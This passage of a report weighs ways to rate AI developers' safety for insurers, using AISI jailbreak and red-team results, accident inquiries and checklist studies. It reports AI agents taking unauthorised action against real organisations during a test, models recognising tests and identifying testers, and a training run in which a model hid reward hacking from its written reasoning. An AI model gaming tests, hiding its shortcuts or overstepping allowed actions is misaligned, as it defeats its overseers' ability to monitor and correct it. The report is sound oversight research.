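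Time to detection is meaningful only when compared with how long an attack takes. If limits on network traffic mean that copying the weights takes ten hours, a team that notices an intruder after three hours can still stop the theft. A team that has cut its detection time from 30 days to twelve hours has improved greatly but would still be too late.

Few such results are public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. But AISI's list of its work up to late October 2026 includes no attempt to steal a developer's model weights. Companies have good reason to keep such results private, because a detailed account would help thieves. An insurer could read the full results in confidence and publish only whether the attackers succeeded and how long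 detection took.

### What outside testers find

Far more information is available about safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system whose safeguards they attacked. A rating based only on whether outsiders could defeat the safeguards would give every company the same mark.

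The time the testers needed was more informative. They compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method for the second. Simple, well-known methods still worked on some other recent systems.

AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences. In a related public competition, models' general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. These findings are encouraging for process scores, because they suggest that a company's efforts affect a result that outsiders can measure. Outsiders cannot yet check whether SaferAI's scores for safeguards predict how many hours the testers need, because AISI's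 report does not name the companies in these comparisons.

Counting the flaws would be a worse measure because it would penalise openness, as counting near-miss reports does. AISI says that testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, but both companies had cooperated with the testers.

AISI also cautions that a jailbroken model's answers may be wrong or useless to a novice. To find out whether the answers are useful, evaluators have to watch novices try to use them.

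### A laboratory check on written tests

AI helps novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent.

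Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use both leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the usual filters on dangerous requests.

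Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

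Other results hint at a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all five tasks together, which the researchers added later, suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

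Even the top of that range is below the 3.4-fold rise, from 5 to 17 per cent, in the computer-based study. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a developer that relied on written tests in mid-2025 would probably have overstated how much its model could help a novice in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often made mistakes in one of the harder tasks, and novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer.

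Overstating a danger is a safer mistake than understating it, but if written tests flag every new model as dangerous, a rater cannot use them to tell which developer's model is the most dangerous.

The trial provides no direct evidence about later models. The newest model participants could use, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, and developers have since released several generations. A model that made fewer mistakes, or used a camera to guide people's hands, might produce a very different result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. The trial also doesn't show what trained biologists could do with AI, or whether a novice could set up a laboratory and obtain the materials.

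The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their main outcome in advance and concealing group assignments from the assessors. Repeating the tasks with a current model would show whether the gap between written and physical tests is closing.

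### Scoring a developer's forecasts

Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters recorded predictions that 27 per cent of participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high. Because the predictions were on record, the experts and forecasters could not claim afterwards to have expected the result.

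A rater could ask developers to do the same before each release. The Brier score measures how accurate such forecasts are:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the developer assigned to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the invented example below, two developers experience the same events.

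| Event | Happened? | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders defeat the safeguards within a month | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Hired attackers reach the weights | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Staff contain the next drill within an hour | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Outsiders find a dangerous ability that the company missed | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.00 |
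| **Brier score** | | | **0.11** | | **0.35** |

B did worse than it would have by saying 50 per cent every time, because it was too sure of its safeguards and staff. An insurer has reason to worry about B even though both companies had the same results, since B is less likely to spend money on fixing weaknesses it does not believe it has.

Four forecasts are too few to show whether a developer forecasts well. A developer that correctly gives each of four independent events a 90 per cent chance will still see at least one fail to happen about a third of the time. The rater should also choose the questions, or developers will pick easy ones.

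Brier scores can make poor forecasts of rare events look good. If the experts' 27 per cent counts as a forecast for each of the 77 people with AI, its Brier score is 0.097. A forecast that nobody would succeed would have scored better, at 0.052, even though four people did. Similarly, a developer that predicts no catastrophe each year will have a perfect score until one occurs. A good score also doesn't prove safety, because a company can predict its own failures accurately and do nothing about them.

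### Drills and a real incident

A rater could test incident response by arranging with a few senior managers to start a harmless fault on a day the staff don't expect, for instance by having an agent use an account it isn't allowed to use. The rater would then record when the fault began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped.

An incident at AISI shows why the starting point matters. For a hacking challenge in July 2026, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

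*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes a technical report that says the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that staff discovered it on 28 July and began to investigate within an hour. A rater who measured response time from discovery would praise the response, but what would have mattered to a victim is that the agents had up to three days from their first unauthorised action.

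Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the behaviour was also more severe than AISI had anticipated. People who design drills and tests can include only the threats they have thought of. AISI has since run simulations to look for unauthorised attacks through the software that other organisations install, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than the company's previous models. Testers can now look for this danger routinely, but they learned about the July behaviour from an accident.

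### When a model recognises the test

Performance tests can be badly misleading. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash describe how Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to meet the emissions limit in the laboratory but switch to another mode on the road, where they emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. Makers of lorry engines had used a similar trick in the 1990s.

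An AI model can behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to. Some models can tell a test from real use, and they can deliberately do badly when instructed to, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models planning to sandbag without instructions and found none, though in a few cases models noticed the test and behaved differently. AISI adds that its search may have missed models that did not reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

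In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sealed test environment had worked out which organisation was testing it and inferred the identity of a human operator. A model with this information could behave better during tests than it would in normal use. Cheating can distort results in the other direction by making a model look more skilled than it is, and AISI found it in all of its hacking evaluations.

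A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Raters can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary work and comparing the results with samples of real use. They cannot rule it out, so a clean result should count for less when the model is good at recognising tests.

### How long a result lasts

In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required several steps. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. AISI also found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed which tasks agents could solve, so a model that fails a test may pass it when allowed more computing power.

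Safeguard test results can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Two months after describing the system that had resisted an expert for seven hours, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. An insurer should therefore record each test's date, model version, computing power and methods, and require a new test when any of these changes substantially. A company's speed in repairing the flaws testers find may remain informative for longer than the number of hours its safeguards once held.

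## Investigations of accidents at organisations that looked safe on paper

After a serious accident, investigators can usually read internal records, watch old videotapes and question staff. They can then compare an organisation's good score with its actual practices, as they did at a nuclear plant, an oil refinery, a drilling rig and the agencies that rated American mortgage bonds.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

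On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it upright. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten through the lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the water, was still doing so. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

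The NRC introduced its current rating system in April 2000 and gave Davis-Besse only green ratings, the best colour, until workers found the hole in March 2002. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that NRC officials held a meeting near the plant the following month to present the previous year's assessment, which put it among the country's top performers. In early 2001, an NRC team had also reviewed and approved the plant's programmes for finding and fixing its own problems. After the hole was found, the NRC would not let the reactor restart until its owner, FirstEnergy, had corrected those programmes.

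There had been warning signs for years.

| Sign | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less, until mid-1998 | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning of the air coolers | Seldom, before 1998 | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Radiation monitor filters | A new filter every month | Clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 |
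| Boric acid on the lid | A light dusting in most places in 1996 | "Mountains", in the words of staff who filmed it in 2000 |

Many people knew about at least one of these signs. A senior manager watched the film of the lid. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about the leak, the coolers and the filters, and one of them knew about the deposits on the lid but did not tell his supervisor. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the agency had failed to use known or available information in its assessments of the plant. Passing the information on might not have been enough, since NRC officials told GAO they would have acted only on signs they considered significant.

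The rating system made these signs easy to ignore. The NRC allows up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, and FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak responsible for most of the damage was about 0.025 gallons a minute. Inspection reports before 2000 had mentioned leakage, boric acid and rust, but the new system left out minor matters, including leaks below the limit. A rater who compared the plant with its own past would have seen unexplained leakage rise to at least two and a half times its old level, although that figure alone would not have shown where the water was coming from.

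The good rating also reduced the chance of anyone finding the hole. The NRC sent its inspectors to plants it was worried about, and its own task force found that in 1999 they spent significantly fewer hours at Davis-Besse than at comparable plants in the region. Fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which kept the rating high. UCS, a longstanding critic of the NRC, also alleges, citing unnamed insiders, that managers sometimes changed the colour of a finding to suit the number of inspectors available. An insurer that audits its best-rated AI developers less often could likewise find fewer problems and keep their ratings high.

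FirstEnergy's internal auditors praised the engineers for their "noteworthy persistence" in making sure that the lid was thoroughly cleaned in 2000, although much of the acid was still on it. The auditors had read a report about the cleaning but had not looked at the lid or the videotapes. In April 2000, an engineer had started the plant's corrosion checklist, noted red-brown deposits and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the form. Some engineers told the NRC task force that they saw little or no value in these checklists.

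A rater of incident response would have learned more by asking why the air coolers kept clogging. Staff handled the clogging as routine maintenance, although it was a symptom of another problem. The plant also had fewer engineers to look for the cause, down from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

The best evidence of danger came from other plants. By the end of November 2001, operators had found cracked nozzles at all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for repeated trials would give the seventh reactor a 7 in 8 chance of having them too. Cracks do not always lead to a hole in the lid, but they justified an inspection. The NRC drafted an order to shut the seventh reactor down by the end of December, then let it run until mid-February.

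GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs of deteriorating safety in how companies run their plants. The NRC refused, saying this would involve it in managing the companies. That is a fair concern for a regulator, but an insurer is free to ask about staffing and postponed repairs before setting a premium.

### The industry's own grade for Davis-Besse

INPO, the nuclear operators' own inspection body, grades every plant from 1 (best) to 5. Its grade for Davis-Besse in the years before 2002 does not appear to be on the public record. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), a chapter of a presidential commission's report, explains that INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. The industry's mutual insurer can also read the grades at INPO's office and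 uses them to set premiums, but may not take copies. About 40 per cent of plants get a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent get a 3 or 4.

Two fragments of INPO's work on Davis-Besse did become public. In the early 1990s the campaign group Public Citizen published a comparison of INPO's evaluations with those of the regulator, the NRC. The NRC replied that the two were in "substantial agreement" on Davis-Besse, but this was years before the damage was discovered, so it is little guide to INPO's later view. In November 2002 INPO's confidential report on the damage was leaked to the *New York Times*. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that INPO blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same.

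INPO could therefore explain the failure afterwards, but outsiders cannot check whether it had foreseen the problem. Confidentiality probably makes plants more candid with their inspectors, but it also lets only INPO and a few insiders test whether the grades predict anything. Confidential audits of AI developers would create the same difficulty.

### Texas City, 2005

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005. BP had been judging its safety largely by its injury rate, which was improving. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel, and BP did so and paid for it (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*). The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary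 of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu reported in a trade journal that the panel found BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

An injury rate is especially uninformative about disasters because it counts a death as one case, the same as a badly cut hand. The Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, and many releases of hazardous material. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* describes problems the panel's consultants found across the company's refineries, including overdue equipment tests and thinning pipes that nobody had dealt with. A rater could have counted the deaths, releases and overdue tests before the 2005 explosion.

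The Board's chairman told the Senate that the equipment that caused the blast dated from the 1950s and that many other companies had long since removed similar equipment. In 2002, after several serious releases, BP considered removing it but decided not to, partly because of the cost. The company had cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and was aiming to cut them by another 25 per cent in 2005. Managers at the refinery did not encourage staff to report bad news.

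A review of BP's documents might have made the company look better than it was. In 2000, its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three dangerous incidents within a fortnight. British investigators thought BP's task force had properly set out what to do next, and the chief executive told staff the company would learn from the incidents. But the Board found that BP never systematically reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes. A developer's report on a security breach could also get the top score from a rater who never checks whether the company's other teams acted on it.

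The nearest AI equivalent of an injury rate is a count of everyday failures, such as invented facts or offensive answers. A company can halve that count without making its model weights any harder to steal.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, five years after Texas City, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, including nine employees of Transocean, which operated the rig for BP. Another contractor, Halliburton, had cemented the well.

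*Changing Business as Usual* describes several favourable assessments from shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP had reported that injuries and spills were down by about 75 per cent since 1999. An expert who monitored its American refineries found that BP had met virtually all its 2009 deadlines for carrying out the Baker panel's recommendations, but said much work remained. Reviewers hired by Transocean surveyed the rig's crew from 12 to 16 March 2010 and judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management".

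The refinery expert was not assessing drilling, so his report is not direct evidence about the rig. The survey did cover the rig and was only five weeks old, but its overall verdict of "relatively strong" hid warnings in the crew's answers. Of those who took part, 46 per cent felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15 per cent felt that there were not always enough people to work safely.

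The survey could not have revealed the decisions that led directly to the blowout. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first getting a good result. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that nobody acted on evidence that valves in the well had probably failed to seal. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission also found that the companies wrongly judged that the well had passed its tests, and that lessons from similar near misses on other rigs had never reached the crew.

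A rater who asked whether Halliburton tested its cement would have recorded "yes". It would have been more useful to ask what the results were and who could stop the job because of them. The same questions apply to an AI developer's tests for dangerous abilities.

A better indicator might not have singled out BP. Blowouts are an extreme form of loss of well control, in which oil or gas flows where the crew cannot stop it. The commission lists 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. Five were BP's, only one of them after 2002. Calculating rates would require the number of wells each company drilled, which is missing here, but these counts are unlikely to have alarmed an insurer. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, which pointed to danger across the whole region but not at BP in particular.

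### Mortgage-backed securities before 2008

Banks made mortgage-backed securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling the right to the repayments in slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first, and those in the bottom slice took the first losses. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded each slice, and the issuing bank chose and paid the agency.

The credit ratings given to subprime mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis are the closest precedent for rating AI developers without a base rate. The rating agencies had plenty of data on ordinary mortgages but very little on large pools of subprime loans, which are made to borrowers with poor credit. They had no data on such pools from a period when house prices fell across the country, so they relied on models instead. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the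 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it developed a model specifically for them.

Donald MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) compares the three-year default rates that Standard & Poor's had assumed with what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original grade | Assumed to default within three years | Defaulted by July 2009 |
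|---|---|---|
| AAA | Less than 0.01% | 0.1% |
| AA | 0.04% | 8% |
| A | 0.09% | 29% |
| BBB | 0.49% | 56% |

The grades ranked the securities correctly, so a researcher who checked only whether better grades went with fewer defaults would have found excellent predictive validity. But securities graded AA, A or BBB defaulted more than a hundred times as often as Standard & Poor's had assumed. An insurer could likewise rank AI developers correctly and still charge all of them far too little. The low figure for AAA also makes those ratings look more accurate than they were, because the top slices are the last to lose money. The Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

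Better information was available from Clayton Holdings, a firm that checked samples of loans for the banks. Clayton rejected 28 per cent of the loans it examined between January 2006 and June 2007, and its clients accepted 39 per cent of the rejected loans anyway. Clayton's former president told the commission that he had offered this kind of information to the rating agencies and that they did not want it.

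Rating agencies probably gave mortgage securities high grades partly because stricter grades would have lost them customers. Experiments with how auditors are paid support this explanation. However, companies that issue ordinary corporate bonds also pay for their ratings, and those ratings held up much better. The agencies could check their corporate grades against decades of defaults. They had no such record for mortgage securities, so a convenient assumption went uncorrected until house prices fell and the loans failed together.

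### Why these cases cannot show how often ratings fail

Each of these cases shows that an organisation can score well and still be in serious danger. The three industrial accidents don't show how often that happens, because they are well known for having surprised people, and well-rated plants that run safely don't get public inquiries.

Davis-Besse is the easiest case to put in context because the NRC rated every reactor. According to UCS, in an average quarter of the system's first decade 80 reactors were in the best category and 23 were in lower ones. If the ratings were worthless, the chance that the next severe fault would occur at a top-rated reactor would be 78 per cent. If the ratings were quite good, and reactors in the lower categories were five times as likely to have such a fault, the chance would be 80 / (80 + 5 × 23), or 41 per cent. The hole at Davis-Besse was therefore less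 than twice as likely under worthless ratings as under good ones, so it is only weak evidence against the ratings.

Another criticism of the system is that plants' self-reported indicators were green more than 99 per cent of the time, so they hardly distinguished one plant from another.

Ratings also have successes, which get less attention. When performance fell at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. The NRC lowered the plant's rating and sent more inspectors, who found more problems, and the owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers. UCS calls this the system at its best. The NRC's intervention may have prevented an accident, but nobody can be sure.

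The mortgage figures do not have the same selection bias, because they cover both the securities that failed and those that did not. They give a failure rate, but only for one housing crash, which hit all the securities at once.

Hindsight bias affects how people read every case. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how events had ended thought the ending more predictable than people who did not. An inspector at Davis-Besse in 2000 did not know, as readers do today, to look for rust and clogged filters. GAO notes that each plant's staff typically wrote several hundred reports a month about problems on site. Even at 200 a month, the country's 65 sites would have produced 156,000 a year, and most of those problems never led to anything serious.

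The same caution applies to the survey of the Deepwater Horizon, in which 46 per cent of the crew believed some colleagues feared reprisals. That figure was a warning only if it was higher than on rigs that never had a blowout. The reviewers also surveyed three other Transocean rigs, so someone with the full results should be able to make at least a small comparison.

A fairer test would hide the outcome. Researchers could collect the records of Davis-Besse and twenty other green-rated reactors up to the end of 2001, remove the names, and ask experienced inspectors which plants they would visit first. The inspectors would have to come from outside the American industry, or they would recognise Davis-Besse from the rust. The warning signs were useful if the inspectors chose Davis-Besse and few others, but too common to help if they wanted to visit fifteen of the plants. Raters of AI developers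 could make a similar test possible by keeping each year's evidence on every company, including those that never have an accident.

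## How scores turn into checklist compliance, and which remedies have been tested

A rater who keeps each year's evidence can also check whether an indicator remained informative after companies learned that it affected their scores. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that it would. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now use the law more broadly to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it is used as a target. The law does not predict how quickly a measure will get worse or whether it will become useless.

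Safety scores can become less reliable in four main ways. Companies shift effort to whatever the rater counts, their paperwork gradually stops matching their practice, they report figures that make them look better than they are, and raters come to depend on the companies they rate. The remedy for this dependence is the best tested, because economists ran a randomised trial of it in India.

### Effort moves to whatever the rater counts

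Suppose a developer can spare one engineer for a year. The engineer could write an access policy for publication, or find out why dozens of forgotten accounts can still read the model weights and clean them up. Only the policy would improve the company's grade in a rating based on documents, although the clean-up would probably do more to prevent theft.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for wages. If an employer pays a bonus for the part of a job that is easy to measure, staff may neglect the rest, and the employer can do better with a flat wage. Likewise, an insurer that can measure only a developer's published policies might get better security by offering no discount for those policies than by offering a large one.

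A training accident at Google shows that penalising a visible sign of a problem can suppress the sign without fixing the problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by taking a shortcut, such as altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Google meant to penalise these shortcuts, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the episode, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

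If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number hidden rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

It was a small run, separate from any model Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode is only an analogy for safety ratings, because training adjusts a model automatically, while managers decide how a company responds. But a rater who deducts points for every weakness a developer reports also penalises the developer for disclosing it.

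*Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a related problem in audits, that auditors can easily drift towards what is easiest to assess instead of what matters most for risk. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models, some of them internal tools with far more permissions than the public product. If an auditor examines only the flagship, the conclusions may be true of it but not of the other versions. Similarly, a public service may have excellent login checks and usage limits while the servers that store the weights are poorly guarded.

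One remedy is to rotate the indicators or keep some undisclosed. Suppose a good security programme consists of 20 practices and the rater has time to check five. If the five are fixed and public, a developer can neglect the other 15 without losing a point. If the rater instead draws five at random each year and announces them on arrival, a developer that neglects ten of the 20 has about a 1 in 60 chance of a perfect score.

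However, random draws make a single year's score less reliable. The same developer has about a 15 per cent chance of passing at least four of the five checks. The rater also has to draw the same five checks for every company, or some will get an easier test.

Complete secrecy would be unfair because companies could not prepare for the standard and outsiders could not challenge the results. Publishing all 20 practices and concealing only the year's selection avoids most of this problem. Current public ratings of AI developers are far more predictable, since the Future of Life Institute kept nearly all its indicators in its latest edition and SaferAI publishes its criteria. People can use the published criteria to correct SaferAI's mistakes, but a developer can also use them to see which sentence to add to raise its score.

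### Paperwork drifts away from practice

Some of the best evidence on what happens to a good checklist when it becomes compulsory comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, which the team is supposed to go through aloud during three pauses. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals or the presence of researchers may explain part of the improvement.

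Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist by making them report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

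Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. They may have had less to gain than some of the original eight, because their patients were already much less likely to die, and three months may have been too short to show a benefit. Staff may also have ticked the boxes without stopping to talk. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital whose records showed 100 per cent compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. No team completed every item in that part, and on average staff carried out less than a third of them.

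The surgical checklist can reduce complications. When Haugen and colleagues introduced it at two Norwegian hospitals, one department at a time in random order, the complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. But Ontario learned little from its compliance figures about whether the checklist was helping patients, and a rater learns similarly little about safety by recording whether an AI developer has a release checklist or an incident plan.

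Auditors can make the gap worse if they mostly check documents. In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined more than 300 corrective actions that companies took on after safety audits. Most were changes to paperwork, which a company could make without anyone going near a dangerous machine, and few dealt directly with a physical hazard. The researchers did not measure accidents, and correcting a procedure sometimes prevents one. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's auditors similarly praised the cleaning of a reactor lid they had not looked at.

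Raters can score whether a company fixed the problems it found, and they can check the fixes directly. They should score serious findings separately, because a security team that closes 18 trivial findings out of 20 has a completion rate of 90 per cent even if the two left open would let an intruder copy the model weights. A developer could also improve its rate by looking for fewer problems, so outsiders need to search a sample of its systems too.

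A rater can directly observe part of each of the three practices this report follows. For security, the rater can ask an engineer to request a copy of the weights and see whether the second approver reads the request. For incident response, the rater can watch staff shut down an agent. For evaluations, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and compare its release records with what staff say in interviews. A company can also make its written commitments match its practice by weakening the commitments, as several developers did with their pause pledges, so the rater should keep the old versions.

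### Companies flatter the figures they report

Since 2008, the US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. Inspectors supply part of the evidence, but for years the homes reported their own staffing levels, and they still report much of the data on residents' health. More stars attract more residents, so homes have a financial reason to make their figures look better than they are.

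Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, checked one of these figures against hospital bills. When a resident breaks a hip, the hospital bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, whether or not the home reports the fall. The researchers found about 150,000 serious falls in the bills, of which the homes had reported only about 58 per cent. Some omissions were probably clerical errors, but a home that reports half its falls can look much safer to families than one that has just as many and reports nearly all of them.

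Since 2018, the government has taken nursing homes' staffing figures from payroll records, which are harder to inflate because the homes also use them to pay people. AI raters could look for records that somebody else keeps, or that the company needs for another purpose. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim has its own logs. A developer's cloud bills can help show how much computing power it used for testing.

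Many facts about a developer have no outside record of this kind, so someone has to check them from inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far an auditor has been able to check such facts.

| Level | Time and access | What it should detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
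| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, decision records, interviews, the model with its safeguards removed | Negligence; a selection of only the favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
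| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. An insurer therefore needs both the verdict and the level. A favourable AAL-1 verdict after three weeks with one model gives little information about how the company guards its weights, and none about models the auditor did not know existed.

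The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for the question of flattery. At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they start from its documents but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The January 2026 proposal recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027. It described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

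Audit results can also become outdated while the model itself stays the same, because a developer can change a filter, connect the model to a new tool or alter who may use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. It proposes a thorough review of slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, a special review whenever there is a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the settings.

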